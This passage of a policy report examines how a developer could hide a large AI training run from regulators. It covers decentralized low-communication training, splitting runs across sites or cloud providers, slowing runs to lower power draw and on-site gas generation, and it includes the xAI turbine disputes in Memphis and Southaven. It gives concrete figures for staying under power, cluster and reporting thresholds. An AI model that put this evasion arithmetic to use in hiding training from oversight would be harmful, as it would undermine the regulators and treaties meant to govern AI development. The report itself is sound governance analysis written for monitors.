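The real tests were much smaller than the simulated ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used thousands of chips and trained models of up to 9 billion parameters. With eight groups, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can generally provide.

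Low-communication training gets less efficient as the number of groups grows. Each group trains on different data, so their models diverge, and averaging many good models can produce one that is worse than any of them. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups suggests that a developer would need six times as much compute as at a single site, although Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate.

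### The largest run so far

The largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). At least 70 unvetted volunteers took part over the internet over the course of the run, and a blockchain system rewarded them.

Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, completing 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. To keep exchanges short, they sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, in a very coarse number format, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This compressed the data more than 146-fold and left the chips computing 94.5% of the time.

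The load was very small by data center standards. Epoch AI's 10 GW design allows about 2.7 kW per chip of this generation, including overheads, so each participant's eight chips draw about 22 kW. An average of 24 participants were active at once, for a total of roughly 0.5 MW spread across many sites.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on some tests of common sense. This shows that about 20 groups can train a useful model using low-communication training. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B.

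Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks that larger decentralized runs are technically feasible but that the projects are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. This is only partly reassuring for a monitor, because the obstacle is recruiting people with chips, and a rich company or a state could buy its own.

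The methods also suit reinforcement learning better than some other kinds of training. Developers increasingly use it to improve a finished model, which attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate nodes can generate these attempts with little communication. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that used more than 800 nodes, generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, developers may be able to spread more of a run across sites. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this kind of training is still poorly understood.

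### Rahman's simulation of a hidden run

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses a simulation to estimate what a determined developer could achieve with small nodes. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty. The simulated developer keeps every node within the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so none has to be declared. The nodes communicate over ordinary 100 Mbps internet connections, and the run can last up to 740 days.

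The simulation starts with the arithmetic that the chips perform and reduces it in two stages. The first accounts for the losses from spreading the work out:

efficiency = interval factor × compression factor × divergence factor × activation factor

The interval factor reflects how long the nodes train between exchanges. It is about 0.91 for a 250-billion-parameter model that trains for 50 steps at a time. The compression factor is 0.99, in line with the results of Covenant-72B. The divergence factor, which covers the loss from averaging many different copies, is usually the most important and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. The activation factor applies only when a model is too big for one node and the developer has to split it between several, which must then send each other compressed activations (the model's intermediate results).

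The second stage accounts for the size of the model. Sixteen H100s have limited memory, so the developer has to train a model too small for the available compute. Training a small model on more and more text brings diminishing returns, so a larger model could reach the same quality with less computation, and the simulation calculates how much less.

The table gives the cheapest configuration for each of three legal thresholds. The power figures assume 1.3 kW per chip, as elsewhere in this report, and are not Rahman's.

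| Compute after the first stage | Nodes | Chips | Power per node | Total power | Compute after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | 21 kW | 42 kW | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | 21 kW | 0.7 MW | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | 21 kW | 98 MW | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The first configuration slightly overshoots its target, which is why its last figure is above 10^24.)

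None of these nodes would stand out by its electricity use, because even the largest configuration would spread its 98 MW over thousands of locations.

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes ten times the compute but 138 times the nodes. In the largest configuration, two nodes share each copy of a 180-billion-parameter model and have to pass activations over the internet. Rahman's figures imply that each chip does about one fifteenth as much arithmetic as in the 34-node configuration, presumably because it spends most of its time waiting for data. Waiting chips use less power than busy ones, so the average draw would be lower than the 98 MW the equipment could use.

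### How good the hidden model would be

The chips in the 4,706-node configuration perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying by the efficiency of 0.39 gives 10^26, and multiplying that by 0.21 to account for the size of the model gives 2.1 × 10^25. The developer could therefore have trained an equally good model at a single site with less than a tenth of the operations. About 820 H100s in one building, drawing 1.1 MW, could have done it in the same 740 days.

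A developer has little reason to hide such a run from California, because training an equivalent model openly would take only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold in SB 53. The same is true of the 34-node configuration in Europe. It exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but an equivalent model could be trained openly with only 6.4 × 10^24. Larger nodes would waste less compute, and neither law limits the size of a cluster, so a developer evading these laws has no reason to limit each node to 16 chips.

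Rahman's results matter more for the draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Two nodes with a combined load of 42 kW could produce a model equivalent to one trained with slightly more compute than that. The treaty does not rely on power monitoring for clusters this small. Its rule on declaring clusters fails here, because two permitted clusters can jointly carry out a training run that neither may carry out alone. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that a government could respond by lowering the permitted cluster size, but notes that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

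In the paper's conclusion, Rahman claims that distributed training under these restrictions can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The simulation does not support this well. The paper's most recent benchmark is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A configuration of 2,880 nodes reaches that figure after the first stage but falls to the equivalent of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP after the second, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

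Other frontier runs are much larger. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times the adjusted value of the 4,706-node configuration. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 200 times the configuration's adjusted value.

Rahman argues that the second adjustment is too harsh, because developers often choose to train small models on a lot of text, which makes the finished models cost less to run. This is a fair objection. Epoch AI's 10 GW design assumes about 25 times as much text per parameter as a common rule of thumb recommends, in line with recent open models. The 4,706-node configuration uses 51 times the optimum, so some of its penalty would also apply to an openly trained model. But even without the second adjustment, the configuration reaches only a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

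Better algorithms would help the hidden developer, since a model trained today with GPT-4's compute would be better than GPT-4. They would also help everyone else, unless a treaty had stopped open training. Rahman's 740-day figure is for a world with such a treaty and much slower progress in chips and software. A hidden model could in time become the best anywhere in that world, but it would first have to overtake existing models, which states could keep using under the treaty regime that Barnett describes.

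The simulation's estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate well beyond the experiments behind them. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the simulation applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real test, used about 200 times less compute than the 10^26 target. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty in the exact values at the top of this range and says that more pessimistic assumptions about compressing activations would halve the adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes.

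The simulation and Epoch AI's naive estimate give different figures for the compute a split run needs, which is another sign of the uncertainty. For 34 groups, Epoch AI's trend implies that a developer needs twice as much compute as at a single site, while Rahman's efficiency figure implies 2.7 times as much. For the 2,353 pairs of nodes in the largest configuration, the trend implies 4.5 times as much and Rahman's figure implies 2.5 times. Nobody has run an experiment large enough to show which is more accurate.

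### A handful of medium-sized sites

Dividing a 10^26 run among, say, eight ordinary buildings may be a more practical way to hide it than using giant data centers or thousands of tiny nodes. A developer could do this because SB 53 does not require anyone to declare clusters.

On H100s, a 90-day run at a single site draws 42 MW. If splitting the run across eight sites requires no extra compute, as tests by Douillard, Rush and colleagues suggest for small models, each site draws about 5 MW. If it requires 1.5 times as much compute, as in the experiments Epoch AI cites, each site draws about 8 MW. Both figures are below the 10 MW at which a data center's cooling equipment starts to look unusual. On chips three years newer, each site would draw 1 to 2 MW.

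This plan relies less on extrapolation than Rahman's largest configuration does. Researchers have tested the method with eight groups, and suitable connections already exist between many data centers. Still, nobody has publicly shown that it works for a 10^26 run, and Google's largest published tests are much smaller.

Splitting the run gives the monitor eight chances to find it. Suppose the monitor would have a 90% chance of finding a single 42 MW site, and its chances of finding each smaller site are independent. Then the split helps the developer only if the chance of finding each smaller site is below about 25%, because at 25% the chance of finding at least one of the eight is again 90%. If the chance for each site is 10%, the chance of finding at least one falls to 57%.

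Clymer's program failed to spot sites below 10 MW. For sites that small, 25% seems high if the monitor has only electricity records and satellite images. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study measures how often power-based methods mistake other work for AI training.

Finding one site is also weaker evidence than finding an undivided run. An inspector who finds 4,000 H100s and reconstructs everything they did in 90 days will count about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold. To show a violation, the inspector has to connect the site to the other seven.

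### More sites mean more ways to be found

A run split among many sites needs more people than a run at a single data center, because someone has to rent every room, install the servers and repair them. Rahman points out that a small team could run a secret cluster inside one secure building, whereas a network of thousands of nodes needs a large workforce, and any worker could reveal the operation.

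Hardware failures alone would keep many of these people busy. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the 75,296 chips in Rahman's largest configuration would have about 36 failures a day. Technicians could fix some remotely, but the rest would require regular visits to 4,706 locations. The 34-node version would have a failure only about every four days, which one or two people could handle.

The risk of discovery grows in the same way. Suppose each location has a 0.1% chance per year of giving the project away, for instance through a suspicious landlord, a burglary or a disgruntled employee. Over two years, the chance that at least one location does so is 0.4% for two nodes, about 7% for 34 and over 99.9% for 4,706. The 0.1% is invented, and the locations would not be fully independent, but a much lower figure would give a similar result for thousands of nodes.

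Discovering one node would not necessarily end the run, because a run based on Decoupled DiLoCo could continue without it. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once. Rahman expects that discovering one node could yield evidence about the others, such as purchase records or the names of staff, but concedes that a regulator might be unable to prove that a particular node belonged to a larger run.

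Buying the chips also leaves evidence. The largest configuration needs 75,000 H100s, about $3.8 billion worth of hardware. Dividing the purchase into small orders resembles splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, which financial investigators already know how to look for. Rahman therefore trusts chip registries, memory limits, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work more than technical monitoring, and rates internet traffic monitoring as weak.

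These replies are strong against a run split across thousands of nodes, but much weaker against one split across two or 34. A monitor might catch a project with hundreds of employees, but 34 server rooms may need no more staff than a small company has. Heim and Pilz's argument about fiber construction does not apply to small nodes, which use the ordinary internet.

### Dividing a run among cloud providers

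A developer can also split a run without building anything, by renting chips from several cloud companies at once. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Each company would see only a moderately large job, not the full run. Low-communication training makes this much easier because the rented clusters no longer need fast links between them.

Electricity monitoring helps little here because the data centers are known, their chips were already running, and the load looks much the same whichever customer is using them. The monitor has to rely on the cloud companies' own records.

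According to Ansari, cloud providers already log the kinds of chips each customer uses, the hours of use, power draw, and network use. In cooperative settings, software has used such data to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy. But accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers, and each provider's records cover only its own machines.

A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If a developer rents 3,200 from each of ten providers, each provider sees a job of about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, even though the full run reaches it.

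Kryś and colleagues, like Heim and Pilz, see information sharing between providers as the remedy. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. If the ten providers in the example had to report any customer who passed 5% of 10^26 FLOP, all ten would send a report, and a regulator could add up the reported amounts.

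The regulator would also have to know that the ten customers were one developer. It could rent through ten companies, so providers would need to check who owns and controls each customer. The United States introduced identity checks for foreign cloud customers in a 2023 executive order, but revoked the order in January 2025. Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is moving too slowly, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

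A low reporting threshold would also lead to reports on many innocent customers. Five percent of a 10^26 FLOP run takes only 1,600 H100s for 90 days, which an ordinary AI company might well rent. The system would miss chips that a developer owns and chips rented from providers in countries that do not take part. A developer could therefore rent most of the compute from participating providers, keep each share below the threshold, and get the rest elsewhere.

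## Training more slowly to lower the power draw

A developer can also keep a run in one building and use fewer chips for longer. On the same hardware, the power draw then falls in proportion to the duration, while total energy stays the same. For a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s:

| Duration | H100s needed | Average power | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 42 MW | 91 GWh |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 21 MW | 91 GWh |
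| 365 days | 7,900 | 10 MW | 91 GWh |
| 740 days | 3,900 | 5 MW | 91 GWh |

At 5 MW, the site no longer needs the large cooling plant that makes a 42 MW site look unusual. On chips three years newer, the 740-day run would draw about 1.2 MW, a load typical of a hospital. Slowing down does less to hide larger runs, since a 10^27 FLOP run on H100s would still draw 51 MW over 740 days.

The slow run also needs only an eighth of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect small quantities of chips to be easier to obtain outside a control regime, for example by diverting them during transport. A developer can both slow a run and split it, and Rahman's node counts are already based on runs of 740 days. Finishing the same runs in 90 days would take more than eight times as many nodes.

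### Which rules a slower run can slip under

Training more slowly can bring a run below a limit on power, chips or computing speed, but not below a limit on total FLOP. The thresholds in SB 53, the EU AI Act and the draft treaty's training ban are all set in total FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run therefore crosses the same thresholds whether it takes 90 days or 740, though the slower run is harder to notice.

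Some proposals also limit computing speed. One of the thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten compare, proposed by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit computing faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the top speed of about 10,000 H100s. The 90-day run would break this limit, but the same run stretched beyond about 290 days would not. The slower run would still need a license, which the proposal requires for training above 10^25 FLOP.

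A speed limit without a limit on total FLOP would leave a large gap. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 2.6 × 10^26 in 740. A limit on total FLOP closes this gap, but a monitor can enforce it only by adding up computation over the whole run. The 740-day run performs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in any 90-day period, so a regulator who checked each quarter separately would find totals well below California's threshold.

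### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer who trains for too long ends up with a worse model than one who starts later with better technology. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this tradeoff to derive a formula for the longest run worth doing.

They imagine a developer who wants to do as much training as possible by a fixed date and has to choose when to buy chips and begin. Each day of waiting gets the developer slightly better chips but leaves one less day for training. If chips improve at a rate g per year, waiting raises the amount of computing per dollar at that rate. It also uses up a fraction of the remaining time, and one day is a larger fraction of a short run than of a long one. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years.

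Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates go into the same sum:

T = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + investment growth)

T is in years, and the growth rates are continuous annual rates, each equal to the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, not 2.

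Rahman applies the formula to the world as it is and to a world under the draft treaty. The continuous rates are in brackets.

| | Present growth | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.37× a year (0.315) | 1.06× a year (0.058) |
| Software efficiency | 3× a year (1.099) | 1.5× a year (0.405) |
| Investment in training | 3.5× a year (1.253) | 1.03× a year (0.030) |
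| Sum of rates | 2.67 | 0.493 |
| Longest useful run | 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months | 2.03 years, or about 740 days |

Restricting AI progress therefore makes slow hidden runs more worthwhile, and the more the treaty slows research, the less power a patient violator needs. At present growth rates, a developer who trained a 10^26 FLOP model on H100s for the full 4.5 months would need about 27 MW. Under the treaty, the same developer could train for 740 days at 5 MW, with little risk of being overtaken by someone who started later.

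The size of this effect depends mostly on software progress, which makes up 82% of the sum in the treaty case. The draft treaty is meant to stop algorithmic progress, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. He chose the growth rates after corresponding with the treaty's authors. The longest useful run would be about five and a half years if the treaty held software progress to 10% a year, and about ten months if it didn't slow software progress at all.

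### Objections to the formula

Rahman's 4.5 months may be too short even for today's world. Epoch AI now leaves out investment growth, because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run and so has less reason to wait for a larger budget. Its updated estimate is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. This estimate probably fits a hidden developer better, since a secret project's budget need not grow as fast as the industry's. In the treaty case, leaving out investment growth makes little difference, and the estimate is about 790 days.

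*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an analysis from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the formula with data on 95 training runs. It concluded with more than 95% confidence that the formula does not describe how developers have chosen training durations. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. Chips also improve in jumps every year or two, so waiting a few weeks usually gains nothing, and chips keep their value after a run ends. Even so, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with all but the strictest of the formula's limits.

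More importantly for a hidden run, the formula gives the best duration, not a cutoff. The same model implies that, after allowing for better algorithms and any growth in the budget, a run of twice the best length achieves 74% as much by the deadline as a run of the best length, and a run of three times the best length achieves 41%. At present growth rates, a 740-day run would achieve only 7% as much if the best length is 4.5 months, but 45% if it is 8.6 months. A developer who cared more about secrecy than performance might accept the loss in the second case.

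### How the risk of discovery builds up

A longer run also gives the monitor more time to find it. If the monitor has a 5% chance of discovering the run each month, the chance of discovery is 14% after 3 months, 46% after 12 and 71% after 24. The 5% and the other monthly chances below are invented, only to illustrate the tradeoff between duration and size.

A constant 5% is unfair to the slow run, because a smaller site should be harder to find. Suppose the monthly chance is 5% at 42 MW, so that a three-month run has a 14% chance of discovery. Stretching the run to 24 months cuts the power to an eighth, about 5 MW. Whether this helps depends on how quickly the monthly chance falls with power:

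| How the monthly chance falls | Monthly chance at 5 MW | Chance of discovery in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5% | 71% |
| With the square root of power | 1.8% | 35% |
| In proportion to power | 0.6% | 14% |
| With the square of power | 0.08% | 2% |

Training more slowly helps the developer only if the monthly chance of detection falls faster than the power draw. If it falls more slowly, finishing quickly would be safer.

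Random chip inspections come close to the break-even case. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers a monitor who knows about all of a developer's chips and regularly inspects a random sample for records of forbidden training. Using fewer chips makes each inspection less likely to include a chip used in the run, but a longer run is inspected more times. If a run uses a fifth of the developer's chips and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it, then by Shavit's formula, training for 100 times as long on a hundredth as many chips lowers that chance only to 87%. This result doesn't apply to chips the monitor doesn't know about.

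Training more slowly probably makes a run harder to find by satellite, at least when it brings the power draw below about 10 MW, the size below which Clymer's program missed data centers. Slowing a 42 MW run to less than 10 MW could greatly reduce the chance that a satellite search would find it. Slowing a 400 MW run to 50 MW would help much less, because the site would still need large cooling equipment.

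Slowing a run gives monitors more time to discover it through informants and paper trails. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and checks on who has held each chip could work even against small clusters. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. A 5 MW site needs fewer technicians than a 42 MW site, but both need people who can train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for a monitor to interview many of them. Over two years, some members of a secret team will probably quit, quarrel with a manager or have second thoughts.

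These risks can outweigh the benefit of looking smaller. Suppose 4 percentage points of the 5% monthly chance of detection come from satellites and electricity records, and 1 point comes from people and paperwork. Even if the 5 MW site were invisible to satellites and utilities, the remaining 1% a month would give a 21% chance of detection over 24 months, compared with 14% for the fast run. Slowing down by this much lowers the total chance of detection only if the risk from people and paperwork is below about 0.64% a month.

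A moderate slowdown does better under the same assumptions. Stretching the run to 13 months would bring its power draw just below 10 MW. If that were low enough to avoid detection through satellites and electricity records, the total risk of detection would be 12%. Slowing the run further would add months in which informants could expose it, with little gain in concealment.

All these calculations treat each month as an independent chance of discovery, which is more reasonable for informants than for satellites. An analyst who mistakes a data center for a warehouse in January will probably make the same mistake in June, so repeated images may add little. Construction is also visible for only a limited time, however long the training lasts. The table therefore overstates how quickly physical evidence accumulates against a slow run.

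Rahman recognizes that longer runs give investigators more time and that faster runs are more visible, but does not quantify either effect. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to use most of the available time, and claims that evaders who stopped after six months would still exceed the relevant compute thresholds by wide margins. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's cheapest configurations, which only just reach their targets in 740 days. After six months, each would have done about a quarter of the work. The 4,706-node configuration would have reached about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold, and the two-node configuration would not yet have violated the draft treaty's ban. A developer who wanted to finish that quickly would have to buy several times as many chips.

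### What can go wrong in a two-year run

Hardware failures are less of a problem than the long duration suggests. A 10^26 run takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours at any speed, so at the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the developer should expect roughly 1,400 failures. That is about 15 a day over 90 days but only two a day over 740 days, which a small team could handle. However, the failure rate may rise as the chips age, and replacements would be hard to get under a treaty that tracked new chips.

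Mistakes waste more time in a slow run. Sevilla and colleagues point out that bugs sometimes force developers to throw away half-finished runs. Restarting from scratch halfway through loses 45 days of a 90-day run and more than a year of a 740-day run. Developers save copies of the model during training and can often return to one, but this doesn't help if the flaw was there from the start. A team with 3,900 chips also has little spare capacity for testing its methods before committing to them.

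The chips also become outdated during a long run. If performance per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, chips on sale at the end of a 740-day run will do about 2.6 times as much work with the same electricity as those on sale at the start. The developer could replace its chips partway through, but that would mean another secret purchase and more deliveries to the site.

A model trained slowly may also be outdated by the time it is finished. If software efficiency triples every year and the developer keeps the original training method throughout, a competitor could match the finished 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the run took 90 days, the competitor would need about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers can adopt some improvements during training, and *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports that, according to people in the open-source AI group EleutherAI, researchers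 sometimes switch to new methods partway through. But changes to the model's basic design are hard to make once training is under way.

Under the treaty's assumed growth rates, the same two-year delay does much less damage. A competitor would need about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the finished model, and could not legally train at anywhere near that scale.

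## Generating power on site

Splitting a run or slowing it down reduces the power each site draws. A developer can instead keep the draw the same and generate the electricity on site (behind-the-meter generation), so that no utility has a record of selling it. This targets the second premise of the detection argument, that someone other than the operator can observe the load.

A site with its own generators may still have a grid connection, for part of its supply or as a backup. An islanded site has no grid connection, so its generators must supply all of its power.

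A backup grid connection leaves some evidence with the utility. The site's monthly consumption disappears from the sales records, but the utility still knows how much power it has promised to deliver if the generators fail. A 100 MW site that wants full backup also needs a 100 MW substation. Operating without any grid connection (islanding) removes the substation, the connection request and any effect on the grid's total load, but the developer has to buy spare generators to keep the chips running during repairs.

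Generators also create records that a grid-connected site would not have. A supplier has to sell and deliver the fuel, a manufacturer or leasing company knows where its turbines went, and in many countries an environmental regulator has to approve their emissions. Many of these records are public in the United States. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang et al., 2026) tracked the growth of one private power plant through gas pipeline contracts, a turbine lessor's financial filings and state regulators' documents. The site's contracted pipeline capacity rose on May 7, 2026, the same month the plant reached 1.5 GW.

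### What a 100 MW gas plant gives away

Most developers who generate their own power use natural gas. The quickest option is a simple-cycle turbine, which burns gas in compressed air to spin a generator and releases the hot exhaust. A typical one needs about 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. For a 100 MW site:

fuel per day = 100,000 kW × 24 hours × 10,000 Btu per kWh = 24 billion Btu

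A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,040 Btu, so the site burns about 23 million cubic feet a day. Burning gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the site emits about 1,270 tonnes a day. The 42 MW run from the earlier examples would need 9.7 million cubic feet a day, or about 870 million over its 90 days.

Gas in these quantities normally arrives by pipeline. A tanker truck carries roughly 0.8 million cubic feet of gas in liquefied form, so a 100 MW site without a pipeline would need about 28 deliveries a day. A site at a gas field could avoid both the trucks and the public pipeline, but the field's owner would know where the gas was going.

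A monitor can use the same arithmetic to estimate a plant's size from a fuel contract or an air permit. xAI's application for a plant in Southaven, Mississippi, listed potential emissions of more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. At the rate above, a plant emitting 6 million US tons a year would be generating 1.17 GW continuously. The plant's planned capacity is 1.2 GW, according to *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026).

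Private generation also makes a site much hotter. A turbine that burns 10,000 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour converts only 34% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A 100 MW plant releases about 190 MW of heat, mostly in its exhaust, on top of the 100 MW that leaves the computing halls. The exhaust leaves through a few stacks at several hundred degrees Celsius, so a thermal camera can detect them much more easily than a slightly warm roof and can show which turbines are running.

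The turbines are loud too. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight to "think of the jet engine".

Turbine exhaust also contains nitrogen oxides, smog-forming gases that satellites can measure. The amount depends on whether the operator has installed selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines emit about 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour without SCR and 0.04 kg with it. At those rates, a plant generating 100 MW would emit about 46 kg an hour without SCR and 4 kg with it.

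Waits for some large gas turbines have exceeded five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Such a long wait gives a monitor plenty of warning if the manufacturer shares its order book. But developers can lease smaller, trailer-mounted turbines much sooner. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit described below say xAI installed 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, in less than five months.

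### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case of private generation for AI involves xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. It has run turbines without air permits at two sites about a year apart. The number of turbines changed quickly:

| Date | Site | Turbines on site | Air permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | None; application pending for 15 |
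| July 2025 | Memphis | 15 | 15 |
| December 2025 | Southaven | 27 | None |
| March 2026 | Southaven | 33 | None for these; a permit for 41 permanent turbines, not yet built |
| August 2026 | Southaven | 69 | As above |

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a chronology of the dispute. In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, but gave few details. Turbines began to arrive soon afterward, and residents noticed. On August 1 the law center, a nonprofit that represents local groups, asked the county health department for any permits and learned there were none.

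In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That April the law center published photographs, taken from a small aircraft, that showed 35. The mayor replied that only 15 were running, so the law center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. According to Gas Outlook, the images showed heat from 33 of the 35.

xAI had relied on an exemption that allowed it to run turbines for 364 days without a permit, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue. The company then removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. An appeal against the county's decisions failed in December, when the local air pollution board dismissed it as moot.

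By then xAI was doing the same in Mississippi. In July 2025 its affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven to supply Colossus 2, a second data center across the state line in Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no permits because they would stay on flatbed trailers, which made them "mobile" and "temporary". The first turbines arrived in August. The public found out in November, when neighbors began complaining about the noise.

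The 114-acre site is largely hidden from public view. One resident told Floodlight that she had no idea xAI was coming until black fences went up across the street. In late January 2026 Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 of the 27 turbines running. Public records it obtained showed that 18 had been in use since at least November.

The drone flight came about two weeks after the EPA said that even portable turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulator responded that the decision still belonged to the states. In March the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines with SCR, and xAI brought in six more temporary turbines. The NAACP sued in April. In May it asked the court to shut the turbines down immediately, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

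The company kept adding turbines while the case was pending. By August it had 69 with a total capacity of 1.77 GW, and only 14 of them had SCR. At the end of July it had agreed with the regulator on a schedule for removing all 69 by July 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) quotes the company's statement and reports that residents have also sued over the noise.

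In October the NAACP won two rulings. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case on xAI's side but denied the department's request to dismiss it. The department had called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request for dismissal. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources because they are very large and do not propel themselves, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

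Neither ruling stopped the turbines. Mississippi's regulator said it was not a party to the case and the order did not bind it. It had already let xAI run some of the turbines for five months beyond the usual 12 because the permanent ones were late. In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal the court's refusal to dismiss the suit (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

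### How far the case applies to a hidden site

xAI was not hiding its data centers. It had announced the first one, the local chamber of commerce had announced the second, and the regulators knew about the turbines. The law center's pilots knew where to fly. The case therefore says little about whether a monitor could find an islanded site that nobody had announced.

This case is better evidence about what a monitor can learn once it suspects a site. A nonprofit with a borrowed aircraft counted the turbines and showed which ones were running, disproving a public official's account within about two weeks. The Southaven noise complaints are also informative because they started at about the same time as the turbines and came from people who had heard nothing about the project.

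However, these methods need access that a foreign government lacks. It cannot fly a drone over another country's power plant or file a public records request there, and a remote site has no neighbors to complain. To monitor an undeclared site abroad, it would have to rely mainly on satellites and informants.

The case is less encouraging about the fourth premise, that the monitor learns of the run in time to act. Everyone involved knew about the Southaven turbines by early 2026, and they were still running at the end of the year. In the 15 months after the first ones arrived, a developer could have completed five 90-day training runs. The turbines kept running partly because the state had approved them and the federal government had taken the company's side. A government that wanted to stop a forbidden run would presumably act faster, but a developer is well placed to keep operating when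 its own government wants the project to succeed.

The Southaven turbines average 26 MW each, so a 42 MW run would need two, or three with a spare. Two or three trailers behind a factory would attract far less attention than 69.

### Detecting a gas plant from orbit

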